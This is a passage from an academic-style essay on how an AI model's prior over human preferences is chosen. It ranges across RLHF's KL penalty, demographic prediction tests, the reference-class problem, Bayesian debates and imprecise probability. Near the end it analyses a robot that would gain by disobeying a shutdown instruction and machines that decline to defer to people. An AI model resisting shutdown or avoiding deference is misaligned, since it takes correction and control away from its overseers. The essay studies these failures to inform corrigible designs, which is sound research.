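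E[r(x)] − τ·D(π, π₀).

Here x is a text that π produces, r is the reward function fitted to people's comparisons, and π₀ is the pretrained model. D is the relative entropy, the average of ln(π(x)/π₀(x)), and τ sets how heavily training penalises departures from π₀. Combining the two terms gives

−τ·E[ ln( π(x) / (π₀(x)·exp(r(x)/τ)) ) ],

which is largest when

π(x) = π₀(x)·exp(r(x)/τ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and exp(r(x)/τ) as the likelihood. Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring text.

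Suppose the pretrained model gives a short answer with probability 0.7 and a long one with probability 0.3, and the reward function scores the long one higher by 1. After training, the probability of the short answer is 0.68 if τ is 10, 0.46 if τ is 1, and about 0.0001 if τ is 0.1. The developer who sets τ therefore decides how much weight the feedback gets relative to the prior. In practice the penalty may matter less than the formula suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that the penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early.

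On this reading, a language model is a prior over texts, not over preferences. The formula has one reward function for everybody and no term for what a particular user wants. That reward function also comes from a small group of people. Korbak and colleagues point out that most such studies recruited crowd workers only from the United States, or from the United States and Southeast Asia. In two well-known projects, these workers agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time.

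A developer who wants a prior over preferences has to instead describe a user to the language model and ask what that person would choose. The answers could serve as the population distribution for people of that description if they match what such people really choose.

### How well language models predict different groups

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) describes early tests with conflicting results. Argyle and colleagues found that models given a social background answered much like people with that background, but Santurkar and colleagues found large gaps between models' opinions and those of American demographic groups, even when they steered the models towards a group.

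Later tests show that accuracy depends on whose preferences are being predicted. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) examined small models such as Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and every model in the study predicted the preferences of college-educated participants more accurately than those of other participants.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) reports a larger test of 23 open-weight models, using 43,402 ratings by 971 people of how polite, intimate or offensive texts were. These ratings are judgements rather than preferences, but they test the same ability to predict a group's answers. When the models had no description of the rater, their ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated people. Adding a description improved the predictions of 10 of the 11 models that had only been pretrained. Among the 12 that had also been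 trained to follow instructions, it helped five, made no difference to two and made five worse.

The groups differed in a way the average doesn't show. Describing the rater as Black made the instruction-tuned models' ratings less similar to those of Black raters than giving no description. The table shows how this happened for offensiveness, rated from 0 to 1.

| Group | How far the group's ratings lie from the overall mean | How far the description moved instruction-tuned models |
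|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

The models exaggerated a real difference for Black raters and produced a false one for women. A prior built this way would contain stereotypes instead of actual frequencies. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, and stronger current models may do better, but in this test the descriptions helped larger models no more than smaller ones.

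Other recent work finds that models' answers vary too little between people. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), replacing a person's entire demographic identity moved a model's answers to survey questions by less than 2% of their error. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that models often give very similar answers for groups of people who differ substantially.

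Better methods can recover some of the missing variation. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, had models generate several perspectives within each group instead of one. This brought the predicted distributions of opinion 8.4% to 26.4% closer to the real ones than an earlier method did. Information about the individual also helps. Occhipinti and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Orlikowski and colleagues and by Sorensen and colleagues, in which people's past ratings or stated values predicted their judgements better than demographic labels did.

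### The reference-class problem

Anyone who estimates a prior from data about people has to decide which people to include. John Venn raised this difficulty in 1866, and Hans Reichenbach later named it the problem of the reference class. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, define it for a person who belongs to two groups, neither of which contains the other. If an outcome is more common in one group than in the other, the frequencies alone don't determine a single probability for that person.

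Suppose the new user of the short-answers assistant is writing on a phone and learning a new subject. Data from earlier phone users suggest a Beta(7, 3) prior, and data from earlier learners suggest Beta(4, 6). The assistant gives a short answer when its estimate is above one half.

| Choices so far | Estimate from phone users | Estimate from learners | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
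| None | 0.70 | 0.40 | short or long, depending on the class |
| 2 short, 3 long | 0.60 | 0.40 | short or long, depending on the class |
| 20 short, 30 long | 0.45 | 0.40 | long under both |

If the user keeps choosing short answers 40% of the time, the assistant would give different answers under the two priors until the user has made more than 20 choices. More evidence shrinks the gap here, as expected from convergence theorems, but many people would give up on the assistant before making that many choices.

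Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Here that would be phone users who are also learners. If the company has had only three of them, it has no reliable statistics for that class, and the rule doesn't determine which of the two broader classes to use.

Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that versions of this problem affect the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations of probability, although some philosophers think it affects only frequentists, who define probabilities as frequencies. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) agrees that treating probabilities as degrees of belief doesn't remove the problem, because one still has to work out which facts should constrain those beliefs. An assistant's prior is a degree of belief, so this argument applies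 to it.

### Can a model choose the class?

Statisticians can reply that nobody has to pick one class, because a hierarchical model can include phone users, learners and everyone else at once. For the three people in the overlap, the model's estimate lies between what they chose and what the broader classes predict. As the overlap grows to include more people, the estimate depends more on the choices of the people in it.

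This is an improvement over choosing a class by hand, but the result still depends on how the model combines the classes. Suppose half of all choices are for short answers, and that being on a phone and being a learner are independent given the answer chosen. Bayes' rule then multiplies the two odds, 7/3 and 4/6, and gives a probability of 0.61 for a short answer. A model that averages the two classes gives 0.55. If learners use their phones mainly to read long explanations, the true figure could be far lower than either. This can't be inferred from the separate averages, so with little data on learners using phones, the estimate depends mostly on the model's structure and its hyperprior.

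The classes can also come from the data. Chajewska and Koller assumed that their patients fell into a few unknown types. Within limits they had set, they let an algorithm find the types and each type's typical utilities. They tried one, two and three types on 51 women's answers about 22 outcomes, and three fitted best, but they warned that the database was too small to establish the true structure. They also had to fit the model separately to answers given using gambles and answers given using a visual scale, because the two methods are known to produce very different utilities.

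Roth and Tolbert think that training a statistical model amounts to finding reference classes automatically and doesn't avoid the problem. But they show that large amounts of data make it less serious. Suppose two models disagree by more than ε about a substantial share of people. One can split these people by which model gives the higher probability and take the larger group. The models' average predictions for that group differ by more than ε, so at least one must be more than ε/2 away from the observed frequency. Correcting that model reduces its squared error. Since the error can't fall below zero, repeating the procedure eventually leaves two models that agree about nearly everyone.

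The data requirements are moderate. Roth and Tolbert estimate that if two models start with a squared error of at most 0.1, roughly 34,000 observations would bring their predictions within 0.05 of each other for 95% of people. A company with that much data doesn't have to choose arbitrarily between two models that give many users different priors.

The guarantee doesn't extend to any particular user, who may be among the remaining 5% or may differ from others about whom both models agree. It also covers only predictions that can be checked. The company can observe whether users chose short answers, but not whether those were the answers they wanted, so it still needs a human model to infer preferences from choices.

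### Bad data and small groups

Frequencies are only as reliable as the data they come from. If most users accept whatever an app shows first, a prior fitted to their choices will favour the app's default. If a survey mostly reaches young people, a prior fitted to its results will mostly reflect their values.

Statisticians can correct for an unrepresentative sample when they know whom the survey missed. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, collected conversations between 23,404 people and 28 AI models, then fitted a hierarchical model and weighted the results to match census data. Age was the demographic factor that most divided people over which AI models were better, a pattern that unrepresentative samples tend to hide. Weighting can't correct the bias towards the default, because everyone in the sample may share it.

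An accurate prior can still disadvantage a small group. Suppose 95% of users choose a short answer four times out of five, and the other 5% choose a long answer four times out of five. A user from the smaller group picks a long answer every time. The table shows how many such choices it takes before the assistant switches to long answers.

| Prior | Long choices needed |
|---|---|
| Flat | 1 |
| The two groups, in their true proportions | 3 |
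| A single Beta distribution with the same mean and variance | 6 |

The single Beta distribution does worst for this user because it combines two distinct groups into one broad population. Modelling the groups separately halves the delay. The flat prior is quicker still, but it leaves the assistant guessing on everyone's first answer, and it would switch a typical user to long answers after a single untypical choice. The true proportions do best on average, but the smaller group has to spend more time correcting the assistant.

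Using the wrong group can also be insulting. Roth and Tolbert recall that a white woman at a Washington club ordered the historian John Hope Franklin, a Black member, to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were Black and few of its members were, so a frequency based on race alone would have supported her guess. But the attendants all wore uniforms and Franklin didn't. She used a broad class when she could have found a better one by looking at his clothes. An assistant would make the same mistake if it relied on demographic labels and ignored what a user had just said.

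Defenders of population priors can answer that an improbable need can still be a high priority. If 2% of guests have a nut allergy, an assistant that maximises expected utility will still ask before serving nuts, because the possible harm is large. This is a good reply when the data include people with allergies, but if they don't, a prior that copies the observed frequencies gives allergies a probability of zero, and the assistant never asks. A hierarchical model can reserve some probability for kinds of people who are missing from its data, but someone has to choose how much to reserve.

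## The view that the prior is a judgement for people to make

How much probability to reserve for people missing from the data is a judgement, and subjective Bayesians think every prior involves judgement. They treat a probability as a person's degree of belief, and require only that a person's degrees of belief follow the rules of probability.

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed this view independently between the world wars, and Leonard Savage did much to bring it into statistics. *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962) records a debate in London that Savage opened with a lecture. Savage defines a person's probability for an event by the highest odds they would give when betting on it. Someone who would stake as much as 3 to win 1, but no more, has a probability of 3/4.

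### The betting argument

Suppose an assistant assigns a probability of 0.6 to the traveller being thrifty and 0.6 to the traveller being hurried, although exactly one of these is true. By its own odds, it should pay 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if the traveller is thrifty, and the same for a ticket worth 1 if the traveller is hurried. The two tickets cost 1.20 and pay back 1, so the assistant loses 0.20 either way. If both probabilities were 0.4, an opponent could buy both tickets from it for 0.80 and collect 1. Nau, in *Coherent Assessment of Subjective Probability*, proves a general version of de Finetti's theorem: either a person's betting odds obey the laws of probability, or someone can bet against that person and be certain to win.

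This argument excludes very little. It allows probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, but also 0.99 and 0.01. Savage nevertheless claimed that subjective probability makes statistics less subjective, because analysts already rely on judgement when they choose experiments and methods, and a prior makes those choices consistent with one another. The same applies to an assistant, whose prior helps to determine what it recommends first, when it asks questions, and how quickly it changes its mind. A designer who sets these behaviours one at a time has more freedom, and may choose a combination that no set of beliefs would justify.

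Subjective Bayesians also think stating a judgement is more honest than following a rule that hides one. De Finetti (1951), in *Recent Suggestions for the Reconciliation of Theories of Probability*, objects to the idea that someone with no opinion should use a uniform prior, because a uniform prior is as specific an opinion as any other. Having no opinion is different from holding that one, just as having no idea of the temperature is different from believing it is zero degrees. He allows uniform priors, but thinks anyone who adopts one has chosen an opinion and should say so.

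Savage admits that the approach has serious defects. People's probabilities are vague, like the price at which they would sell their car. Once people know the answer, they also find it hard to say honestly what they would have bet beforehand. A designer who has already watched an assistant at work faces the same difficulty, and may describe a convenient prior as what they believed all along.

### The exchange between Berger and Goldstein

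In 2006 the journal *Bayesian Analysis* published a debate between James Berger, who defends objective priors, and Michael Goldstein, who defends subjective ones. In *The case for objective Bayesian analysis*, Berger (2006) argues largely from practice. Most people who use statistics have no training in turning expert opinion into a prior. A psychiatrist once asked Berger how to estimate the probability that a patient with a positive test has a disease when the frequency of the disease and the accuracy of the test are uncertain. Berger gave each unknown rate a Jeffreys prior, and the psychiatrist had the method running in a spreadsheet within hours. In simulations, its 95% intervals missed the true value about 5% of the time and were narrower on average than those of the standard methods.

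*Subjective Bayesian Analysis*, by Goldstein, describes problems in which experts' knowledge is essential. In one of them, software testers at the telecoms company BT knew how their programs tended to fail. Goldstein's group expressed this knowledge as a network of probabilities and used it to design eight tests, which together were more efficient than 233 that the testers had designed.

Goldstein also compares two people who each get nine answers out of ten right. Joan says whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first, and Harry predicts coin flips by extrasensory perception. Goldstein is fairly convinced by Joan but not by Harry. If a person with a real ability is equally likely to have any success rate between 1/2 and 1, nine right answers out of ten favour ability over guessing by about 18.5 to 1. This raises a prior probability of 0.5 to 0.95, but raises one of 0.001 only to 0.02.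 Similarly, what an assistant should conclude when its user accepts nine suggestions out of ten depends on its prior for how often people accept suggestions out of habit.

Both sides made concessions. Berger, in his *Rejoinder* (2006), describes himself as "a complete subjective Bayesian" about the philosophy of reasoning, and warns that he has argued for a more extreme position than he perhaps holds. He also thinks a single coherent objective method for every problem is unattainable. Goldstein (2006), in *Subjectivity and objectivity in Bayesian statistics*, accepts automatic priors when data is plentiful or the problem isn't important enough to justify a full analysis. He objects mainly to the word "objective", which he would reserve for conclusions that any reasonable prior would support. Kass (2006), in *Kinds of Bayesians*, thinks Berger and Goldstein would very likely reach similar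 conclusions from the same data. This is less reassuring for an assistant's first action, when it has no data about its user.

Fienberg, in *Does it make sense to be an "objective Bayesian"?*, calls the search for the objective prior fruitless. Berger replies that he is looking for good priors in specific situations, not for one grand principle. This is a reasonable aim for standard models that statisticians use repeatedly, but priors over human reward functions have no comparable record of use.

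Berger's complaint about hidden judgements is much like de Finetti's. He criticises analysts who convert an unknown quantity θ to a scale ψ = g(θ) that runs from 0 to 1, then put a flat prior on ψ. This gives θ the density |g′(θ)|, so choosing g amounts to choosing the prior. For example, under the noisily rational formula, a flat prior on the probability that someone picks A over B implies a 0.46 probability that the utilities of A and B differ by less than one unit. A designer who called this prior neutral would be making that judgement about utilities without stating it.

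Berger also doubts that betting coherence is always the right test. Suppose a person's rating x of an option is its true value θ plus a standard normal error. Almost any objective method gives a probability of 1/2 that θ is below x, whatever x is. An opponent can exploit this by betting at even odds that θ is below x whenever x is positive, and above x whenever x is negative. The opponent's average gain for each unit staked is 2Φ(−|θ|), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and this is positive for every θ. Berger thinks that coherence is too strong a requirement when the aim is only to communicate what the data show. But an assistant acts on its probabilities, so this defence hardly applies to it.

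### Whose judgement?

Savage's theory describes one idealised person, but an assistant's prior affects several real people. The designer understands the assistant and has to give it some prior. The user knows most about their own preferences, but the assistant needs a prior before the user has told it anything. Other people have an interest too, because the assistant can also harm them if it guesses wrongly about what its user wants.

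The designer's judgement is the easiest to obtain, but the designer's company may gain from a particular prior. For example, an assistant that rarely stops to ask may sell better. Berger describes a similar problem in drug approval. Most of the scientists whose opinions would go into the prior for a clinical trial work for the company seeking approval, so regulators prefer objective methods.

De Finetti proposes a way to compare decision rules when people's priors differ. One rule is better than another for the group if it has a lower expected loss under each person's prior. Suppose an assistant can act at once, ask first, or do nothing. An action that the user welcomes is worth 1, an unwelcome one is worth −4, and asking always subtracts 0.1. If p is the probability that the user would welcome the action, acting is worth 5p − 4, asking is worth p − 0.1, and doing nothing is worth 0. Asking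 is best for anyone whose p lies between 0.1 and 0.975, so a designer who puts p at 0.9 and a consumer group that puts it at 0.3 would agree that the assistant should ask.

If the designer's p were 0.99, the designer would prefer to act at once and the consumer group would still prefer to ask. Both would rank asking above doing nothing, so de Finetti's comparison rules out doing nothing, but it doesn't settle whether to act or ask. Someone would have to decide whose judgement prevails, and subjective Bayesianism has no rule for that.

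### Never giving a live possibility zero probability

A person can be coherent and still give zero probability to something that might be true, but most subjective Bayesians advise against it. Dennis Lindley called this advice Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it might be mistaken. In the two-flight example, an assistant that starts with zero probability that the traveller is thrifty will stay at zero whatever the traveller chooses, while one that starts at one in a billion will pass one half after 18 cheap choices in a row.

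The same applies to possibilities the model leaves out. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that a robot can go on making mistakes indefinitely if its model of preferences omits something the person cares about. Russell's no-harm guarantee also depends on which hypotheses the prior includes, which is a reason to keep the prior broad.

The rule still leaves designers to decide which possibilities to include, and they can't list preferences that nobody has thought of. They could reserve 1% of the probability for "something else", but that hypothesis doesn't predict any particular behaviour, so it has no likelihood to use in Bayes' rule, and it doesn't rank actions. The machine needs a separate instruction for preferences outside the list, such as obeying the human when every listed hypothesis predicts their orders badly, as in Milli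 and colleagues' test for missing features.

### When human and machine start from different priors

In an assistance game both players know P₀, so economists would call it a common prior. The human needs to know P₀ because the best move depends on how the robot will interpret it. In the game that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac analyse, the human's strategy depends on the robot's current beliefs, and the human can work those out only by starting from the robot's prior.

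Their block-building task can show what happens when the human is wrong about that prior. Suppose the robot treats the human as someone working alone. The human wants the second shape, with one block at the side and one on top, and believes the robot gives the first shape a probability of 0.2. Placing a block at the side would raise this to 0.33, by the formula given earlier. The human therefore places a block at the side, expecting the robot to put the last block on top. But if the robot started at 0.5, the same move raises its probability for the first shape to 0.67, so it puts the last block at the side too and finishes the wrong shape. A human who knew the robot's prior would have placed a block on top, which fits only the second shape.

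The two players also need to agree on what the human's actions mean. Hadfield-Menell studies a task in which the human doesn't yet know which of several options is best, and the robot chooses which one to try based on the human's actions. The pair can learn as well as possible if the human uses these actions purely as a code, but they can do arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes the actions differently.

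Real users don't know an assistant's prior, and few would understand one written as a formula, so they have to guess from experience how the assistant will interpret them. Stating its starting assumptions in plain language would help them, which is a practical argument for making the judgement openly.

### Starting points that people have written down

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, assign starting weights to moral theories. They imagine a firefighting robot in a hospital during a military blockade. Two rooms are on fire, and the robot can deal with only one. One room contains an unconscious patient, and the other contains scarce insulin that could save many people later. The robot weighs utilitarianism, which favours the action with the best consequences for everyone's well-being, against a rule to help anyone in immediate danger. In this example, they give each theory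 a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.5.

The robot has little time to predict how long the blockade will last, so its utilitarian estimate for the insulin room is unreliable. Szabo and Modgil therefore give that estimate a factor of 0.1. Multiplying utilitarianism's credence by this factor, then rescaling so that all the credences sum to one, lowers its weight for that room from 0.5 to 0.09.

Szabo and Modgil treat credences as a stand-in for the share of people who support each theory, so a survey could replace the 0.5. A survey of moral opinion would not supply the 0.1, which is a judgement about the robot's abilities. That judgement can also lead the robot to choose an action that every theory ranks lower. Suppose one theory scores action A at 10 and action B at 9, and another scores them at 2 and 1. Both theories rank A higher. If the weights are 0.09 and 0.91 for A but 0.5 and 0.5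 for B, A's weighted score is about 2.7 and B's is 5, so the robot chooses B. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods can reverse a unanimous ranking in this way. They regard this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and not necessarily as a flaw.

Developers also write down starting assumptions in behaviour specifications, documents that describe how a model should act. One example is the constitution Anthropic uses in training Claude. If such a document includes an assumption about what users want when they haven't said, that assumption functions as a prior, even if it isn't stated as a probability.

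A default contains less information than a prior, however. Suppose a specification makes short answers the default, and wrongly giving a short answer is as bad as wrongly giving a long one. Any probability above one half that the user wants short answers would justify this default. But if each time the user chooses a long answer favours the hypothesis that they want long answers by 4 to 1, a model that started at 0.55 should switch after one such choice, and a model that started at 0.95 should switch after three. The default doesn't determine how readily the model should abandon it, so another instruction or training has to.

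### Is the choice arbitrary?

One objection is that if coherence is the only constraint, a designer can choose almost any prior and defend it as a judgement. Goldstein answers that a judgement needs reasons, so experts should explain what supports the distribution they report, show how far other experts disagree, and test it for signs of error, as scientists do with any other model.

Berger's experience suggests that eliciting priors from experts is hard to do well. He worked on a model of cars' fuel economy with about 3,000 parameters. There was effectively no data on some of them, so his team asked engineers for priors. Although the engineers knew statistics and received extensive training, their first distributions were much too narrow, and different engineers' distributions almost never overlapped. An analyst can also learn only a few features of a prior from interviews, and fills in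 the rest with a convenient shape. Berger adds that published studies seldom explain the process in enough detail for readers to check it.

Overconfident experts are a particular problem for an assistant because they can give it too narrow a prior, which can stop it from asking when it should, as in the off-switch game.

Designers can also test a prior by its consequences. Draper (2006) argues in *Coherence and calibration* that all Bayesian work is subjective and needs to be both coherent and well calibrated. If an assistant is well calibrated, users will choose short answers about 80% of the time when it gives that choice a probability of 0.8. Designers can measure this, and can run simulations before release to see how often the assistant asks questions and which users it serves badly. These checks would expose many bad priors. But they test predictions about behaviour, so designers can't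 use them to choose between two accounts of a person's preferences that predict the same behaviour, such as Armstrong's pair, in which the person wants one thing under one account and its exact opposite under the other.

Checking a prior is also different from adjusting it until the machine behaves as its designer wants. Berger thinks analysts who tune a prior until the answer "looks nice" should at least say so. A designer might widen a prior beyond what they believe just to make the machine ask more often. But the wider prior would also change what the machine learns from each answer and which actions it proposes. It would be more honest to keep the prior the designer believes and add an explicit rule about when to ask.

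Reasons and checks therefore narrow the choice of prior, but not always to one. Designers who consult several careful experts may still get distributions that barely overlap, as Berger did. They then have to pick one expert, average the answers, or build a machine that takes all the answers into account.

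## The view that no single prior should be used

A designer whose experts disagree could give the machine all of their distributions instead of choosing one. Some philosophers and statisticians recommend using a set of distributions whenever the evidence is too weak to single one out, even when there are no experts to consult. A more radical proposal is to drop probabilities over preferences altogether and look for methods that do well whatever people want.

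### Sets of priors

The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley did much to develop the theory of sets of priors, which most writers call imprecise probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee whose members each hold one distribution and update it by Bayes' rule. If the members' probabilities that a traveller is thrifty run from 0.3 to 0.6, the machine doesn't rank either thrifty or hurried as more likely, and it doesn't treat the two as equally likely.

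Levi allows this because a precise probability can be "unwarranted and arbitrary" given the evidence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*. The supplement also describes Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin's example of three tennis matches. In the first, you know that the players are about equally good. In the second, you have never heard of either player. In the third, you know that one is much better, but not which. The probability that the first server wins seems to be one half in each match, although your evidence is very different from one match to the next.

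A Bayesian can answer that one prior over the players' relative skill captures the difference, with a narrow peak for the first match and two peaks for the third. This works for those two matches because the evidence supports those shapes. But for the second match, nothing you know supports one shape over another.

Mark Kaplan, another philosopher on Levi's side, distinguishes indifference from indecision. An assistant that considers a beach holiday and a mountain holiday equally good for a stranger should book the beach holiday as soon as its price drops by a pound. An undecided assistant needn't, because it knows too little about the stranger's preferences for a pound to settle the choice. Richard Jeffrey agreed that rational people can lack precise probabilities, but said he would still adopt a uniform distribution as an accurate description of his uncertainty, which Kaplan would consider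 unjustifiably precise.

### One booking, two priors

Neth's hotel example can show how a machine might act on a set of priors. Suppose asking is free and the assistant can't decide between two priors over what the booking is worth to Alice, one uniform from −40 to 60 and the other uniform from −60 to 40. Under the first, as before, booking at once is worth 10 and asking is worth 18. Under the second, booking at once is worth −10 and asking is worth 8 (0.4 × 20). Asking is best under both, so the assistant can ask without choosing between the priors.

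Now suppose asking Alice reduces the expected value by 12, perhaps because she is asleep. In the table, an option's regret under a prior is the best option's expected value minus its own.

| Option | Value, −40 to 60 | Value, −60 to 40 | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book at once | 10 | −10 | −10 | 10 |
| Ask first | 6 | −4 | −4 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The best option now depends on the prior, and the choice also depends on the rule for acting on the set of priors. Maximality, the rule that Walley favoured, excludes an option only if some alternative is better under every prior in the set, so it permits all three options here. The worst-case rule, which maximises the lowest expected value, leads the assistant to do nothing. Minimax regret, which minimises the largest shortfall from the best option, leads it to ask.

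Levi's own rule, E-admissibility, permits an option only if it is best under at least one prior in the set. The philosopher Seamus Bradley describes Walley's rule as more permissive. With just these two priors, E-admissibility excludes asking, which comes second under both. But Levi also requires the set to contain every weighted average of its members, since each average is a possible way to resolve the conflict between them. Asking is best under any average that gives the first prior a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, so Levi's full theory permits it.

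The rules also differ in how much they would sacrifice for an answer.

| How the assistant decides | It asks if the cost is below |
|---|---|
| Either prior alone | 8 |
| Worst case over both priors | 8 |
| One prior, the even average of the two | 13 |
| Minimax regret over both priors | 18 |

Maximality requires the assistant to ask below 8, permits all three options between 8 and 18, and rules out asking above 18. Defenders of a single prior can point to the third row, where averaging the two priors already makes the assistant readier to ask than either prior alone would, because the disagreement between them makes Alice's answer more informative. Levi would reply that the evidence doesn't favour an even average over a lopsided one.

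### People who can't compare their options

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that a machine will misjudge the people it serves if it ignores that they can be undecided too. In their version of the assistance game, the human sends the robot a record of choices. The robot uses it to update a prior over the human's utility function, then proposes an alternative to the status quo. It can carry out the proposal, drop it, or defer to the human.

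Suppose Alice cares about comfort and savings, with no fixed rate of exchange between them. A hotel is 3 points better than a friend's flat for comfort and 2 points worse for savings. If a survey forces her to choose, she may put a weight w on comfort and 1 − w on savings, with w varying from day to day. She picks the hotel when 3w − 2(1 − w) is positive, or w is above 0.4. If w averages 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.1, she picks the hotel about 69% of the time.

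When a person with several aims is forced to choose between two options, a machine that assumes she has one utility function will conclude that she makes mistakes, even if each choice was reasonable. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such forced choices look like noisy choices, and that the apparent noise is greatest when the person's aims conflict. This matters because a robot has less reason to defer to someone it considers unreliable. Developers usually collect RLHF comparisons by making people pick one of two answers, a procedure that Benavoli and colleagues consider flawed from the start.

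Their remedy is to let people say that two options are incomparable, and to represent each person by several utility functions. One option then dominates another only if it scores higher on all of them. No alternative ever dominates deferring to a rational human. This is weaker than the original off-switch theorem, in which deferring was at least as good as every alternative. If Alice can't compare the hotel with the flat and keeps the flat by default, deferring leaves her at the flat. Booking the hotel at once gives her more comfort but less savings, so neither booking nor deferring dominates the other. Benavoli and colleagues say that their robot stays undecided in such cases and takes no action, but dominance alone doesn't require inaction.

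Their robot also keeps a single prior throughout. They respond to the criticism that machines should use sets of probabilities by distinguishing how a machine learns from what it learns. A machine can use ordinary Bayesian updating to discover that a person's preferences are incomplete. Their results therefore support a richer model of people's preferences, not a set of priors. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that kept only its best estimate of the utility function never deferred. Robots that approximated the posterior in three different ways did defer, and made broadly similar decisions.

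The paper then applies the framework to shutdown. Suppose the human's utility is the value of the robot's tasks plus a bonus of 100 if the robot obeys an instruction to shut down or stay on. If each task is worth 10, a robot with eleven tasks left gains more by disobeying an instruction to shut down. A larger bonus only raises the number of tasks at which this happens. An infinite bonus would make every obedient option infinitely good, so the robot couldn't rank its tasks. Benavoli and colleagues instead use a lexicographic order, which compares options by obedience first and by the value of tasks only when obedience is equal.

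No belief about the value of the tasks can then outweigh the instruction, so this behaviour doesn't depend on the robot's prior over them. Benavoli and colleagues think designers should build in this order of priorities, because a robot may fail to learn it from data. For example, if the data omit whether the human had asked for a shutdown, the robot will learn to prefer whichever outcome people chose more often. They admit that strict priorities work badly when outcomes are uncertain. A robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive, since every journey carries some risk of killing someone. They consider shutdown easier because the instruction is clear and its consequences are more predictable. But the same problem arises if the robot is unsure which of its actions might interfere with the off switch.

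### Guarantees without a distribution

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi, Stuart Russell and colleagues (2026), uses no prior over preferences. A human and an assistant play T rounds, with an arbitrary sequence of preferences θ₁, …, θ_T fixed before play begins. In each round the human sees the current preference and acts, the assistant sees only the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1.

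With no distribution, there is no expected reward to maximise. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues instead compare the pair with the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight, one that turns preferences into human actions and one that turns those actions into responses. For a fraction α between 0 and 1, the assistance regret is

R = α·max Σ r(π_H, π_A; θₜ) − Σ rₜ,

where the maximum is over all fixed pairs (π_H, π_A) and rₜ is the reward the players received in round t.

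They construct efficient algorithms for both players with α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. The regret grows no faster than T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the number of available actions, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the best fixed pair would earn 0.9 per round, the players eventually earn at least about 0.57.

The human's algorithm works out a plan for both players and rarely changes it. The assistant runs a separate learner for each human action, and each learner adapts when the best response changes. If the two agree in advance on a code the human can use to send the assistant a new policy, the regret grows no faster than T^(1/2). Over 10,000 rounds, the part of the average shortfall that depends on T is ten times smaller than without the code.

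Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the fraction 0.63 is also an upper limit for efficient algorithms unless RP = NP, an equality between two classes of computational problems that few computer scientists expect to hold. Suppose the human has k possible signals and each of the assistant's actions satisfies some of the possible preferences. The assistant can respond with at most k different actions, so the two players have to find the k actions that together satisfy the most preferences. Uriel Feige proved that beating 1 − 1/e (about 0.63) on this covering problem is intractable in general. The proof for assistance games starts from a case with a uniform distribution over preferences that both players could know, so a correct prior wouldn't remove the limit.

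The guarantee fails if preferences can depend on what the players have done. With three preferences and only two signals, an adversary who chooses each preference after seeing the earlier rounds can hold the pair to an average of one half, while the best fixed pair in hindsight would average at least two thirds. The method also assumes that the assistant sees the reward after every round, which the robot in an ordinary assistance game never does. The guarantee covers a long run of rounds, so it offers little protection on the assistant's first action.

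### Paralysis

Maximality permits all three hotel options whether asking costs 12 or 11. Adding priors to the set can only make more options permissible, so a machine with a wide set of priors could find nearly everything permissible and have no basis for choosing.

One reply is that maximality still settles the easier cases, such as whether to ask when asking costs less than 8, and that the machine can settle the others on different grounds. For instance, a designer could tell it to ask whenever asking is permissible. That is a sensible default, but the instruction then takes the place of a prior in the remaining cases.

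Adam Elga raised a related objection about decisions made in sequence. Suppose the assistant's priors give probabilities from 0.1 to 0.8 that Alice likes cities. It can buy a voucher that gains her 15 if she likes them and loses her 10 if she doesn't, and then a second voucher with the opposite terms. Buying both gains her 5 whether or not she likes cities. But each voucher has a negative expected value under some of the assistant's priors, so maximality permits it to refuse both. Chandler replies that Elga's principle for such sequences is too strong, and that a slightly weaker one is compatible with at least one version of imprecise probability, though not all.

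The worst-case rule is decisive, but it causes a different kind of paralysis because the assistant does nothing whenever every other option looks bad under some prior. Minimax regret avoids this in the hotel example, but the result can depend on options that the assistant rejects. Suppose there is also a hostel, worth −20 to Alice under the first prior and 7 under the second. The hostel's largest regret is 30, so the assistant won't book it. But adding the hostel raises the largest regret of asking from 4 to 11, while that of doing nothing stays at 10, so the assistant now does nothing.

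### Refusing free information

Good's theorem about free information assumes a single prior. Neth points out that machines with imprecise probabilities, or with a strong aversion to bad outcomes, may prefer not to learn what a person wants, and so might not defer to that person.

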